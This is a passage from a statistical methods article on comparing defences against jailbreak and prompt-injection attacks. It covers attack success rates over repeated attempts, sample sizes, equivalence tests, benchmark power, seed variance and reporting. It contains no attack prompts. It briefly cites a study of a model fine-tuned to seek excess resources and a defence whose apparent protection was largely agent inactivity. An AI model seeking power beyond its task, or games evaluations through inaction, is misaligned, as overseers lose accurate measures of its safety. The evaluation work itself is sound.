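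ASR within N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. The share of unbroken cases therefore shrinks as a power of N, much more slowly than the exponential decline for identical cases.

The difference can make a calculated sample size far too small. Suppose α is 0.4 in both arms, the value in one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, and β is 39.6 for defence A and 79.6 for B, so that the single-attempt rates are again 1% and 0.5%. With their correction for small N, the success rates within 100 attempts are 40% and 28%. The team then needs about 245 cases per arm instead of 65. At 100 attempts per case, that is 24,500 attempts per arm, about five times as many as with single attempts.

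Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests, using 12 combinations of two models, three attack methods and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR within 1,000 attempts. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the simpler approach of putting each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N. The simpler approach predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Yet a request with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and only a 5% chance of none in 1,000.

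SABER's largest error was 6 points, so a predicted gap of a few points between two defences would not be convincing. The confidence interval for its main estimator also includes only the uncertainty in α, as if the ASR measured at 100 attempts were exact. With 159 requests and an ASR of 60%, that measurement alone has a standard error of 3.9 points as an estimate of the ASR on new requests.

The power law can fail too. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that it holds only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates itself follows a power law near zero, which a beta distribution always does. According to Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the share of unbroken cases eventually falls exponentially if even the safest case has some minimum chance of failing. Under attack, the results for the small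 model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from a power law, while those for a stronger model roughly followed one. Two defences could likewise follow different curves, so measuring both at the number of attempts that matters is safer than extrapolating either.

### When two success rates are comparable at all

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are meaningful to compare, and different numbers of attempts violate it. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its quantity accurately, and unequal judge errors violate it.

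A published comparison of two attack methods reported attack success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the second had one. If each answer to a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 answers would succeed 98% of the time, so the gap does not show that the first method is better.

In their own experiment on two Llama 2 models, the single-answer ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the ASR within 49 answers rose with temperature because fewer requests had a practically zero chance of success. They also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified requests from another study, and 83% of the requests had at least one successful answer. That study had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request. Its best attack method reached 88% with about 50 attempts, although under a different judge.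 A comparison of defences therefore needs the same number of attempts in both arms, and a published ASR is a usable baseline only if it is reported with the number of attempts allowed.

The test cases can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the same study. By their reading of OpenAI's usage policy, answering was clearly prohibited for only one request, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two. On a set like this, a defence could lower the ASR just by making the model refuse harmless requests.

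## What non-significant results, zero successes and selected results support

In the running example with 100 separate cases per arm, ASRs of 40% and 30% gave a p-value of 0.14. The team cannot conclude from this that the defences are equally good, because the 95% interval for the difference, −3.1 to 23.1 percentage points, includes very large advantages for defence B.

A non-significant result can arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample is too small or the data too variable to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise several large replication projects for counting a replication as successful if neither the original experiment nor the repeat found a significant effect. Small enough samples can virtually always produce that kind of success.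 In the same way, a company could appear to show that its cheap filter matches an expensive one by testing each on 20 cases.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

To show that two defences perform about equally well, researchers first choose a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter to them. They then run an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least Δ in either direction. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one for each direction, and declare equivalence if both are significant. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

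A non-inferiority test is one-sided and checks whether the ASR under defence B is less than the ASR under defence A plus Δ. It is suitable when B is cheaper than A and may be better, but must not be much worse.

For non-inferiority, the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors has to stay below Δ. This happens in 80% of experiments if the true difference d (B's ASR minus A's) is 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors below Δ. Solving for n as before gives

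n per arm = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (Δ − d)²

The first factor is 6.18. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives the same formula with the stricter value of 1.96 in place of 1.645, and limits it to rates not close to 0% or 100%. For equivalence between two equally good defences, 1.282 replaces 0.842, because 80% of a normal curve lies within 1.282 standard deviations of its centre. This raises the factor from 6.18 to 8.56.

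Suppose both defences have a true ASR of 10% and the margin is five points. The formula gives 446 cases per arm for non-inferiority and 617 for equivalence. The sample-size program *artbin*, which uses a slightly different test, gives 457 for the same non-inferiority problem. If the team runs both defences on shared cases, the discordant share replaces the sum in square brackets. With a discordant share of 8%, non-inferiority needs 198 shared cases instead of 446 cases per arm.

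Planners usually assume that the two treatments are equally good, and *Through the looking glass* notes that the required sample is considerably smaller if the new one is slightly better. The team needs 207 cases per arm if B's true ASR is 8%, but 1,344 if it is 12%.

Suppose the team runs 450 cases per arm, and 45 attacks succeed against A and 50 against B. B's ASR is 1.1 points higher, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.5 points, so the defences are equivalent within five points. If the team instead runs 100 cases per arm, and 10 attacks succeed against A and 11 against B, the difference is almost the same, but the interval is −6.1 to 8.1 points and the result is inconclusive. The smaller experiment has a higher ordinary p-value (0.82, compared with 0.59) even though it provides weaker evidence that the defences are equivalent.

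The team has to fix the non-inferiority margin before seeing the data, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest important difference, the same one a planner would use when trying to show an improvement. At an ASR of 10%, a five-point margin accepts a defence that lets through 50% more attacks. The stricter two-point margin requires 2,783 cases per arm.

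Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so that readers can apply their own margins. He acknowledges that he did not set his reference value of ±5 points before taking the measurements. In one experiment, he fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, and tested whether the model sought more resources or influence than its task needed. Its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone. The 95% interval, from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher, lies within ±5. With the model's reasoning switched off, the share was 30 points lower, so equivalence shown in one setting may not hold in another.

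For a claim about training recipes, each run is one observation, and the calculation uses t values instead of normal ones, as in the formula for continuous outcomes in Penn State's *Sample Size and Power*. If the ASR has a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, a 90% interval from three seeds per recipe typically extends 5.5 points on either side of the observed difference. Even an observed difference of zero would therefore usually not establish equivalence within five points. If the recipes are truly equal and the set of cases is fixed, 80% power requires about six seeds per recipe for non-inferiority and eight for equivalence.

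### Power calculated from the observed difference

High "observed power", calculated as if the observed difference were the true one, is not evidence that no difference exists, although some researchers treat it that way after a non-significant result. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this reasoning fails because the p-value completely determines the observed power. For example, a p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a difference of 1.49 standard errors. The observed power is then the probability that a normal variable centred at 1.49 exceeds 1.96, which is 32% regardless of what the experiment compared or how many cases it had. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives about 50%, so a non-significant result from this test never has high observed power.

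The running example had the same power of 32% because the assumed true rates matched the observed ones. That figure is useful for planning only if the team has a reason other than these data to care about a ten-point difference.

Interpreting observed power as evidence also leads to a contradiction. If one comparison has a p-value of 0.06 and another 0.50, their observed powers are 47% and 10%. The first would then count as stronger evidence for no difference, although its data fit that hypothesis less well. The website Replication Index disputes the objection that observed power merely transforms the p-value, because many statistics are transformations of one another. But a transformation still adds no information, and the contradiction remains.

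Hoenig and Heisey also object to treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true difference. With 100 cases per arm, the minimum detectable effect was about 18 points. The confidence interval, which gives the range of differences that remain plausible after the experiment, extends to 23.1 points, so the data do not rule out a 20-point difference.

### When no attack succeeds

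If the true ASR is p and the cases are independent, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the ASR at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack succeeds in 0 of 100 cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its attack success rate (ASR) is 2.95%. If the true ASR were higher, all 100 cases would fail less than 5% of the time.

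Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper limit is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a complication. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, the rule gives an upper limit of 3%, while the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval gives 3.6%.

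The number n must count independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the previous response, has run one trial. If that campaign fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%. The team can lower this limit only by repeating the whole campaign with different experts or seeds.

An upper limit on one defence's ASR does not show that the defence is better than another. If 0 of 100 attacks succeed against B and 3 of 100 separate attacks succeed against A, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. At least 6 attacks would have to succeed against A for the difference to be significant. Setting an upper limit on one ASR also takes far fewer cases than comparing two. If 299 attacks all fail, the ASR is below 1% with 95% confidence, but showing that a defence halves an ASR of 1% takes about 4,670 cases per arm.

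The strength of the evidence from a zero result depends on the rates being compared. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 prompts with no harmful responses is about 14 times as probable if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. These ratios are the factors by which the run should shift the odds between the two rates.

### An audit of eight test suites

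Kaur's power figures for AdvBench and HarmBench come from an audit of eight published test suites. For each suite, she simulated 8,000 comparisons in which the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%. Each arm had as many prompts as the suite, and she applied a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Her paper is a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, but the normal formula provides a check:

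power = Φ(0.005 / √(0.014875/n) − 1.645)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x, and 0.014875 is the sum of the variances for the two rates.

| Suite | Prompts | Power in Kaur's simulation | Power from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59.2% |

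The small gaps are unsurprising, because the normal approximation is rough when the expected number of harmful answers on HarmBench is only four in one arm and two in the other. Kaur's one-sided requirement of 3,679 prompts per arm also agrees with the formula. A two-sided test has a power of only about 13% with HarmBench and 15% with AdvBench.

The audit uses only the size of each suite, so it does not measure quality. XSTest tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The result also depends heavily on the assumed harm rate. For a fall from 8% to 4%, Kaur finds that half of the suites have adequate power. The formula then requires 433 prompts per arm, so AdvBench is large enough and HarmBench is slightly too small.

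The simulations also treat the prompts as independent. If AdvBench's prompts came in groups of ten with a within-group correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 274 independent prompts, and the power would fall to 17%. Running both models on the same prompts would still not give the comparison enough power. If the better model avoided half of the other's harmful answers and added none, AdvBench would yield on average fewer than three discordant prompts, where only one model gives a harmful answer. The exact McNemar test needs at least six to reach significance.

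### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

With 100 separate cases per arm and true ASRs of 40% and 30%, an observed difference must be at least 13.1 points to be significant. Every significant result in favour of B therefore overstates the true ten-point difference. The average significant difference is 17.5 points, or 1.75 times the true one. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. The table shows how the ratio changes with the number of cases, calculated with the normal approximation.

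| Cases per arm | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average significant difference | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 18.6 points | 23.7 points | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 13.1 points | 17.5 points | 1.75 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 9.3 points | 13.3 points | 1.3 |
| 354 | 0.80 | 7.0 points | 11.2 points | 1.12 |

Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated effect sizes in significant results become a problem when power is below 50%. When power is below about 10%, significant results also often have the wrong sign. For example, if the true attack success rates are 40% and 37%, a comparison with 100 cases per arm has 7% power. The average significant difference is then about 16 points, more than five times the true difference, and in 11% of significant results the worse defence appears better.

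The calculation needs a plausible true difference from outside the experiment, because the observed one may be exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin's example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). From earlier research on sex ratios, they expected a true difference well below one percentage point. Even if it were one percentage point, significant results from such a survey would overstate its size about eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

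*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the value of these calculations for designing studies or interpreting results. It prefers alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest difference that can be significant. With 100 cases per arm, this is 13.1 points, and calculating it doesn't require guessing the true difference.

Exaggerated results also lead to follow-up experiments that are too small. If the true difference is ten points, a team that plans for 17.5 would run 107 cases per arm and have a power of 0.34 instead of 0.8. Kaplan's study shows how an estimate can shrink between a preliminary run and the main experiment. In the preliminary run, which covered seven traits, harmful fine-tuning reduced one measure of good behaviour by about 18 points. He selected that trait partly because the change was large and wrote new questions for the main experiment, which found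 a reduction of 12 points. The preliminary interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, so chance alone could also explain the smaller estimate.

### Choosing a seed and adding seeds

Reporting the best of several seeds exaggerates a defence's performance in the same way. If ASRs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, the lowest of five runs averages 3.7 points (1.16 standard deviations) below the recipe's mean, and the lowest of ten averages 4.9 points below it. A team that compared its own best run with a rival's average would find an advantage of this size even if the recipes were identical. Taking the best run in both arms only partly solves the problem, because it favours the recipe whose results vary more.

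A company that still wants to deploy its best checkpoint can choose the checkpoint on one set of cases and measure its ASR on another. Any claim based on that ASR should be about the checkpoint, not the recipe.

Adding runs is sometimes necessary, as when a third run overturned the conclusion that Alotaibi and Ahmed had drawn from two. But the false alarm rate rises when a team tests after each batch of data, stops if the result is significant and otherwise adds another batch. After k equal batches, the test statistic is the sum of k independent normal values divided by √k. If the defences are equally good, the probability that the statistic has gone beyond ±1.96 at least once is 8.3% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

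Sequential tests let a team test results early by using a stricter threshold. Pocock's rule uses the same p-value threshold for every test, which is 0.029 for two tests and 0.016 for five. In the running example with separate cases, a single test needs 354 cases per arm. With two tests, the team would test after 197 cases per arm and continue to 393 if the result was not significant. The power is still 0.8, and the average sample is about 300 cases per arm because the experiment often stops early.

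These thresholds assume a normal test statistic, so they are only approximate for a t-test with a few seeds. Testing twice at 0.025 keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 0.05 with any valid test, but the randomisation test then needs at least five seeds per arm. Researchers can also treat the existing results as a pilot and run a final test on new seeds only, as Bounite and Iklassov did with their eight new keys.

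### Many defences and many attacks

A team that makes ten independent comparisons at the 0.05 level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which keeps this chance at or below 5%. For ten comparisons the threshold is 0.005, so 2.81 replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula. The required sample becomes about 1.7 times as large, from (2.81 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)².

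| Comparisons | Threshold for each p-value | Cases per arm for 40% against 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 354 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 600 |
| 36 | 0.0014 | 734 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 841 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the detectable difference much more when the observations are a few seeds, because the t distribution then has heavy tails. Correcting for ten comparisons raises the detectable difference from 3.1 to about 5.8 between-run standard deviations with three seeds per arm, and from 1.3 to about 1.8 with ten.

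The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer significant results. Suppose a team compares five defences with an undefended model and obtains p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only one result is significant. Holm's method tests the p-values from smallest to largest, dividing 0.05 by 5, then 4, then 3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The first three p-values are below their thresholds of 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, but 0.03 is above 0.025, so three results are significant.

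The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it does not report. Chandrahas highlighted the eight gaps between neighbouring models in a ranking of nine, but applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. A permutation test also needs enough random relabellings to reach the corrected threshold. With 1,000 relabellings, the p-value cannot fall below 1/1,001, so in a set of 100 comparisons even the smallest p-value would miss the threshold of 0.0005.

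A team can largely avoid correcting for multiple comparisons by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the average ASR over all attacks. It also needs no correction to claim that B is better against each of ten attacks, because all ten tests have to be significant. But if each test has a power of 0.8 and the results are independent, all ten would be significant only 11% of the time.

Stricter significance thresholds reduce false alarms, but the differences that pass them overstate the true effect more. With 100 separate cases per arm and a threshold of 0.005, an observed difference has to reach 18.8 points to be significant, nearly twice the true ten points in the running example. To estimate how much the selected defence helps, the team has to test it again on new cases. A claim about the recipe also requires new seeds.

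## Planning a comparison from pilot to analysis

The team in the running example wants to know whether recipe B trains more robust models than recipe A. It has not yet trained the models for this comparison, so it can still choose how many checkpoints and test cases to use.

### The claim and the difference that matters

The team first writes down its claim that models trained with recipe B have a lower average ASR than models trained with recipe A on new attacks from the same pool. It therefore has to sample both checkpoints and cases.

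The team then chooses the smallest difference that matters to it. Replacing recipe A means retraining and rechecking every model in use, which the team considers worthwhile only if B stops at least ten more attacks in every hundred. It therefore plans for a difference of ten percentage points.

The outcome measure should be the ASR itself, not a yes-or-no label such as "robust" for checkpoints below some threshold, because such labels can require many more seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared two kinds of learning agent, one with a memory and one without, trained on a simulated grid world. The study used 30 seeds for each kind, tested every agent on 64 maps and replayed each test three times. Detecting a ten-point difference in success rate would take 11 pairs of seeds. With a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task, it would take 93, because replaying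 the same trained agents was enough to change 8 of 30 verdicts.

### Estimating the variance terms from a pilot

The team trains three checkpoints with each of the two recipes and runs all six on the same 100 cases. It uses this pilot to estimate the seed variance σ_s², the residual variance σ_e² and the variance ω² across cases of the difference between the recipes.

1. For the leftover noise, the team takes each verdict, subtracts the checkpoint's ASR and the case's average over the three checkpoints, and adds back the recipe's overall ASR. It squares these residuals, adds them up and divides by (100 − 1) × (3 − 1). Suppose the average over the two recipes is 0.05.
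2. The variance of the three ASRs, averaged over the two recipes, estimates σ_s² + σ_e²/100. Suppose it is 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Subtracting 0.0005 leaves 0.0009, so σ_s is 3 points.
3. For each case, the team subtracts B's average verdict from A's. The variance of these 100 differences estimates ω² + 2σ_e²/3. Suppose it is 0.083. Subtracting 0.033 leaves an ω² of 0.05.

Miller skips the subtraction in the third step and uses the variance of the case averages, but he assumes many answers per case. With only three checkpoints, skipping the subtraction would give 0.083 instead of 0.05.

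Evaluation noise can affect a result more than the training seed does. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of how training recipes affect models, found that evaluation accounted for most of the noise in a single run.

### Choosing seeds and cases

The variance of the estimated difference is again V = ω²/n + 2σ_s²/S + 2σ_e²/(nS). With three checkpoints and 100 cases, V is 0.0005 + 0.0006 + 0.00033 = 0.00143, so the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. With five checkpoints and 200 cases, the standard error is 2.7 points.

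Multiplying by 2.80 gives minimum detectable effects of 10.6 and 7.5 points, but with so few runs the t distribution has to replace the normal curve. The last two terms of V, here called V_s, come from the spread between those runs. The first term comes from many cases and is much more certain. Satterthwaite's approximation gives the degrees of freedom for such a mixture, here roughly

ν = 2(S − 1) × (V/V_s)²

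This is 9.4 for the smaller design and 19 for the larger one. The table compares the power from the normal curve with the power from the t distribution.

| Checkpoints per recipe | Cases | Standard error | Power for 10 points, normal | Power for 10 points, t | Power for 5 points, normal | Power for 5 points, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3.8 points | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.7 points | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

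Only the larger design has adequate power to detect a ten-point difference, and neither has enough to detect a five-point difference. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 35 checkpoints per recipe with 200 cases, or eight with 1,000 cases.

The normal curve overstates the power of the three-seed design most when the claim covers only the 100 cases tested. The term ω²/n then drops out, the standard error falls to 3.1 points, and the normal curve gives a power of 0.91 to detect a ten-point difference. But all the remaining uncertainty comes from six runs, which leave 4 degrees of freedom, so the actual power is 0.69.

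Reveron-Fonseca also used the normal curve, and concluded that three pairs of seeds can detect a 20-point difference. The seed counts in that study imply that the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 11.7 points. At that standard deviation, a paired t-test with three pairs would have a power of only about 0.38, and reaching 0.8 would take five pairs.

Three seeds are enough for very large effects. For one base model, *DACE* (2026) compares a defence that trains an attacking and a defending model against each other with a rival defence, using three training seeds per method. Its main safety margins are 10 to 100 times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations. A margin of ten standard deviations gives a t of at least 12, which is significant even with 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.007). On harmless requests and on following instructions, the paper treats any ranking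 of the two methods as noise. Its main results tables all come from single runs.

### Allowing for an uncertain pilot

On the pilot's figures, four checkpoints per recipe and 200 cases would already give a power of 0.89 to detect a ten-point difference. However, the estimate of σ_s is based on only six ASRs. If the true value is 3 points, about 16% of such pilots will show so little spread between runs that subtracting the leftover noise gives an estimate of zero or less. A team that trusted such an estimate would train only one checkpoint per recipe.

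These estimates can change a lot, as two studies show. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which examines errors in the notes that AI agents store for themselves, attributed 2% of the variance in one experiment to the seed after three seeds, and 69% after nine. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested agents that search the web before answering. Its estimate of the share of variance due to differences between searches rose from 16.5% to 55% when the number of searches per question increased from two to five, on the same 48 questions.

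A safer plan replaces the estimated variance with an upper confidence limit. If the ASRs are normally distributed, the observed variance s² times its degrees of freedom ν, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-square distribution. That ratio exceeds the distribution's 20th percentile in 80% of pilots, so in 80% of pilots

true variance < ν × s² / (20th percentile of chi-square with ν degrees of freedom)

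Together, the two recipes give the pilot 4 degrees of freedom, for which the percentile is 1.65. The limit is 4 × 0.0014/1.65 = 0.0034. Subtracting the leftover noise of 0.0005 leaves 0.0029, so the team plans for a σ_s of 5.4 points instead of 3.

With that value, power is only 0.54 for four checkpoints per recipe, 0.65 for five and 0.80 for seven, so the team chooses seven checkpoints per recipe and 200 cases. If σ_s is really 3 points, this design has a power of about 0.98, and the caution has added three checkpoints per recipe. A larger pilot would need a smaller margin, because the limit exceeds the observed standard deviation by 56% with three seeds per recipe, 32% with five and 18% with ten. One pilot in five will still produce a limit below the true value.

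### Splitting a fixed budget

The team could also buy more cases and fewer checkpoints for the same money. Let one query, including the judge's verdict, cost 1 unit, and let training one checkpoint cost T units. Every checkpoint faces every case, so the budget is

C = 2S(T + n)

Solving for S and substituting it into V gives

V = (ω² + 4σ_e²T/C)/n + 4σ_s²n/C + terms without n

The first part falls as n grows, because more cases average out more noise. The second part rises, because money spent on queries pays for fewer checkpoints. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of cases:

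n = √[(ω²C/4 + σ_e²T)/σ_s²]

Suppose training a checkpoint takes the same resources as 2,000 queries. The chosen design then needs the equivalent of 2 × 7 × 2,200, or 30,800, queries, and training accounts for 91% of that. With the cautious σ_s, the formula gives 409 cases and 6.4 checkpoints per recipe. The number of checkpoints must be whole, so the team compares the neighbouring designs that need the same resources. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), which studies how much results in automated research depend on the program that implements an idea, chooses between extra programs and extra seeds in the same way.

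| Checkpoints per recipe | Cases | Standard error | Detectable difference, t distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,850 | 3.9 points | 12.9 points |
| 5 | 1,080 | 3.5 points | 11.1 points |
| 6 | 566 | 3.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 7 | 200 | 3.4 points | 10.0 points |

Six checkpoints give the smallest standard error, but with seven the experiment can detect a slightly smaller difference because there are more degrees of freedom. Seven checkpoints also require far fewer cases, so the team keeps its design.

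A prompt-level defence has no training to repeat, and if every case has its own sampling seed, σ_s is zero. A team that compares two protective prompts on one model should then use every query on a new case. With the same ω² and σ_e², Miller's formula gives 118 cases for a ten-point difference and 471 for five points. The ten-point comparison takes 236 queries, less than 1% of the resources needed to compare the two training recipes. If one seed still affects a whole run, as the hash seed did in Agent Security Bench, the team has to repeat runs, but each repeat takes little compute. Bounite and Iklassov needed between 0.5 and 2.4 hours on a graphics processor for a run of 400 cases.

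Measurements suggest that using tokens (the word fragments that models process) on new cases improves precision more than using them on repeated runs of the same cases. Ning and colleagues compared two search policies in three designs that each used about 34 million tokens. The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search. It was 1.18 with 298 questions and three searches each, and 1.54 with 174 questions, two searches each and five answers per search. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for variants of programming tasks.

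Repeats become worthwhile when a new case costs much more than a query. If writing and checking a case costs w queries, the best number of answers per case from each system is

K = √(σ_e² × w/ω²)

If ω² equals σ_e² and a case costs as much as 25 queries, it is worth collecting five answers per case. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the corresponding formula for a single model. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14%. They recommend two or three runs in a pilot, mainly because a single run cannot separate the two kinds of variance.

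### Power by simulation

The formulas assume roughly normal averages, equal seed variances and a t-test. When these assumptions fail, the team can estimate power by simulating experiments and applying the planned test to each one.

```
inputs: S checkpoints, n cases, true difference, ω², σ_s, R repetitions
rejections = 0
repeat R times:
    for each case i:
        draw a[i] and b[i], the chances of success against A and B,
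        with the planned mean difference and variance ω² of a[i] - b[i]
    for each recipe, and for each of its S checkpoints:
        draw one seed effect u
        for each case i:
            shift a[i] or b[i] by u on the log-odds scale
            draw a verdict of 1 with the resulting probability, else 0
    apply the planned test to all the verdicts
    if p < 0.05 and B has the lower ASR:
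        rejections = rejections + 1
power = rejections / R
```

The log-odds scale keeps every probability between 0 and 1. A small shift in log-odds changes a probability p by p(1 − p) times the shift, and the average of p(1 − p) is σ_e² if all the leftover noise comes from sampling. If σ_e² is 0.05, a seed effect with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 in log-odds. The team should adjust this value until the simulated ASRs vary by the intended amount.

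The case probabilities also have to match the pilot. For verdicts of 0 or 1, the variance of a[i] between cases is m(1 − m) − σ_e², where m is the mean ASR. At a mean ASR of 40% this is 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.19, so most attacks must succeed almost always or almost never. A beta distribution with this mean and variance would work. Drawing all the probabilities near 40% would produce far too much leftover noise.

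Before trusting the result, the team sets the true difference to zero, leaves ω² and σ_s unchanged, and checks that the test rejects in about 5% of repetitions, counting rejections in both directions. With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

The running example does not need a simulation because its ASRs are far from zero and it uses a t-test. Simulation is necessary when successes are rare, prompts come in families of unequal size, the judge makes different errors in each arm, or the planned test is a randomisation test with few possible p-values. It is also the simplest way to check a bootstrap that resamples both cases and checkpoints. The simulated power still depends on the assumed σ_s, so the team should also run the simulation with the upper limit of σ_s.

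### Software

No program described in these sources covers the whole plan. *evalci*, a Python library by Chandrahas, reads a table with one row per verdict and provides paired tests, clustered bootstrap intervals, Holm's correction and power calculations. Its power function uses either the formula for two separate proportions or a simulation in which some cases are equally hard for both models. The table has a column for repeated answers but none for the training seed, and neither power calculation includes seed variance. If a team entered all the verdicts from several checkpoints as repeated answers, it would get an interval that does not account for σ_s.

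The open-source evaluation framework Inspect has a stderr() function that, according to Miller, correctly calculates the standard error of a score across questions. This standard error doesn't include variation between training seeds. General programs such as G*Power can plan a t-test on the ASRs of separate runs, which accounts for variation between seeds but not for the sampling of cases. Reveron-Fonseca released code that estimates all the variance terms and uses the normal distribution to convert them into a number of seeds. Bounite and Iklassov released a package that runs randomisation and matched-seed tests on repeated runs. A team has to write a few lines of its own code to calculate the combined standard error.

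### Fixing the analysis

Before the main experiment, the team records the seeds, the rule for drawing cases, the test and the criterion for success. It draws 200 new cases and trains 14 new checkpoints, because it has already seen which recipe did better in the pilot. Krishnamachari recommends running the systems in random order, so that a hardware or software change during the experiment does not affect only one arm.

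In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca kept 64 new maps sealed until the analysis code was final, and the software would open them only for that version of the code. The study had also set in advance a criterion for its main claim, an advantage of at least 15 points with a corrected p-value below 0.05. The observed advantage was 3.3 points with a p-value of 0.041. The study reported the claim as unsupported, although the result would have passed a plain significance test.

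The plan also needs a rule for runs that fail for technical reasons. In four runs by Bounite and Iklassov, the model server rejected every request because of a formatting error, and the benchmark recorded an ASR of 0%. Bounite and Iklassov give such cases a third verdict, "inconclusive", and report how many there were. They also report how often the agent acts. When one defence lowered an agent's ASR by about 26 points, 69% of the attacks it stopped ended without the agent using any tool, which means that much of the apparent protection was inactivity. For a chat model, the team can record how often each checkpoint refuses harmless requests.

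### A report that readers can check

Suppose the seven checkpoints from recipe A have ASRs of 36, 38.5, 39.5, 41, 42, 44.5 and 45.5%, and the seven from recipe B have 27, 29.5, 31, 32, 33.5, 34 and 37%. From the verdicts on individual cases, the team estimates ω² as 0.050. It could then write:

> We trained seven models with each recipe, using new seeds, and ran each model once on the same 200 test cases, drawn at random from the pool. The mean ASR was 41.0% for recipe A (standard deviation between models 3.3 points) and 32.0% for recipe B (3.3 points). Recipe B lowered the ASR by 9.0 points (standard error 2.4, 95% confidence interval 4.2 to 13.8, t = 3.8 with 39 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The interval applies to new training seeds and new cases from this pool, but not to other base models or attacks. We fixed the test and the sample size in advance to give a power of 0.8 for a ten-point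 difference, assuming a seed standard deviation of 5.4 points. We cannot tell from these data whether the advantage reaches the ten points we had set as worthwhile. All 2,800 verdicts were conclusive. We publish every verdict with its seed and case number, the analysis code, and the judge's error rates for each recipe.

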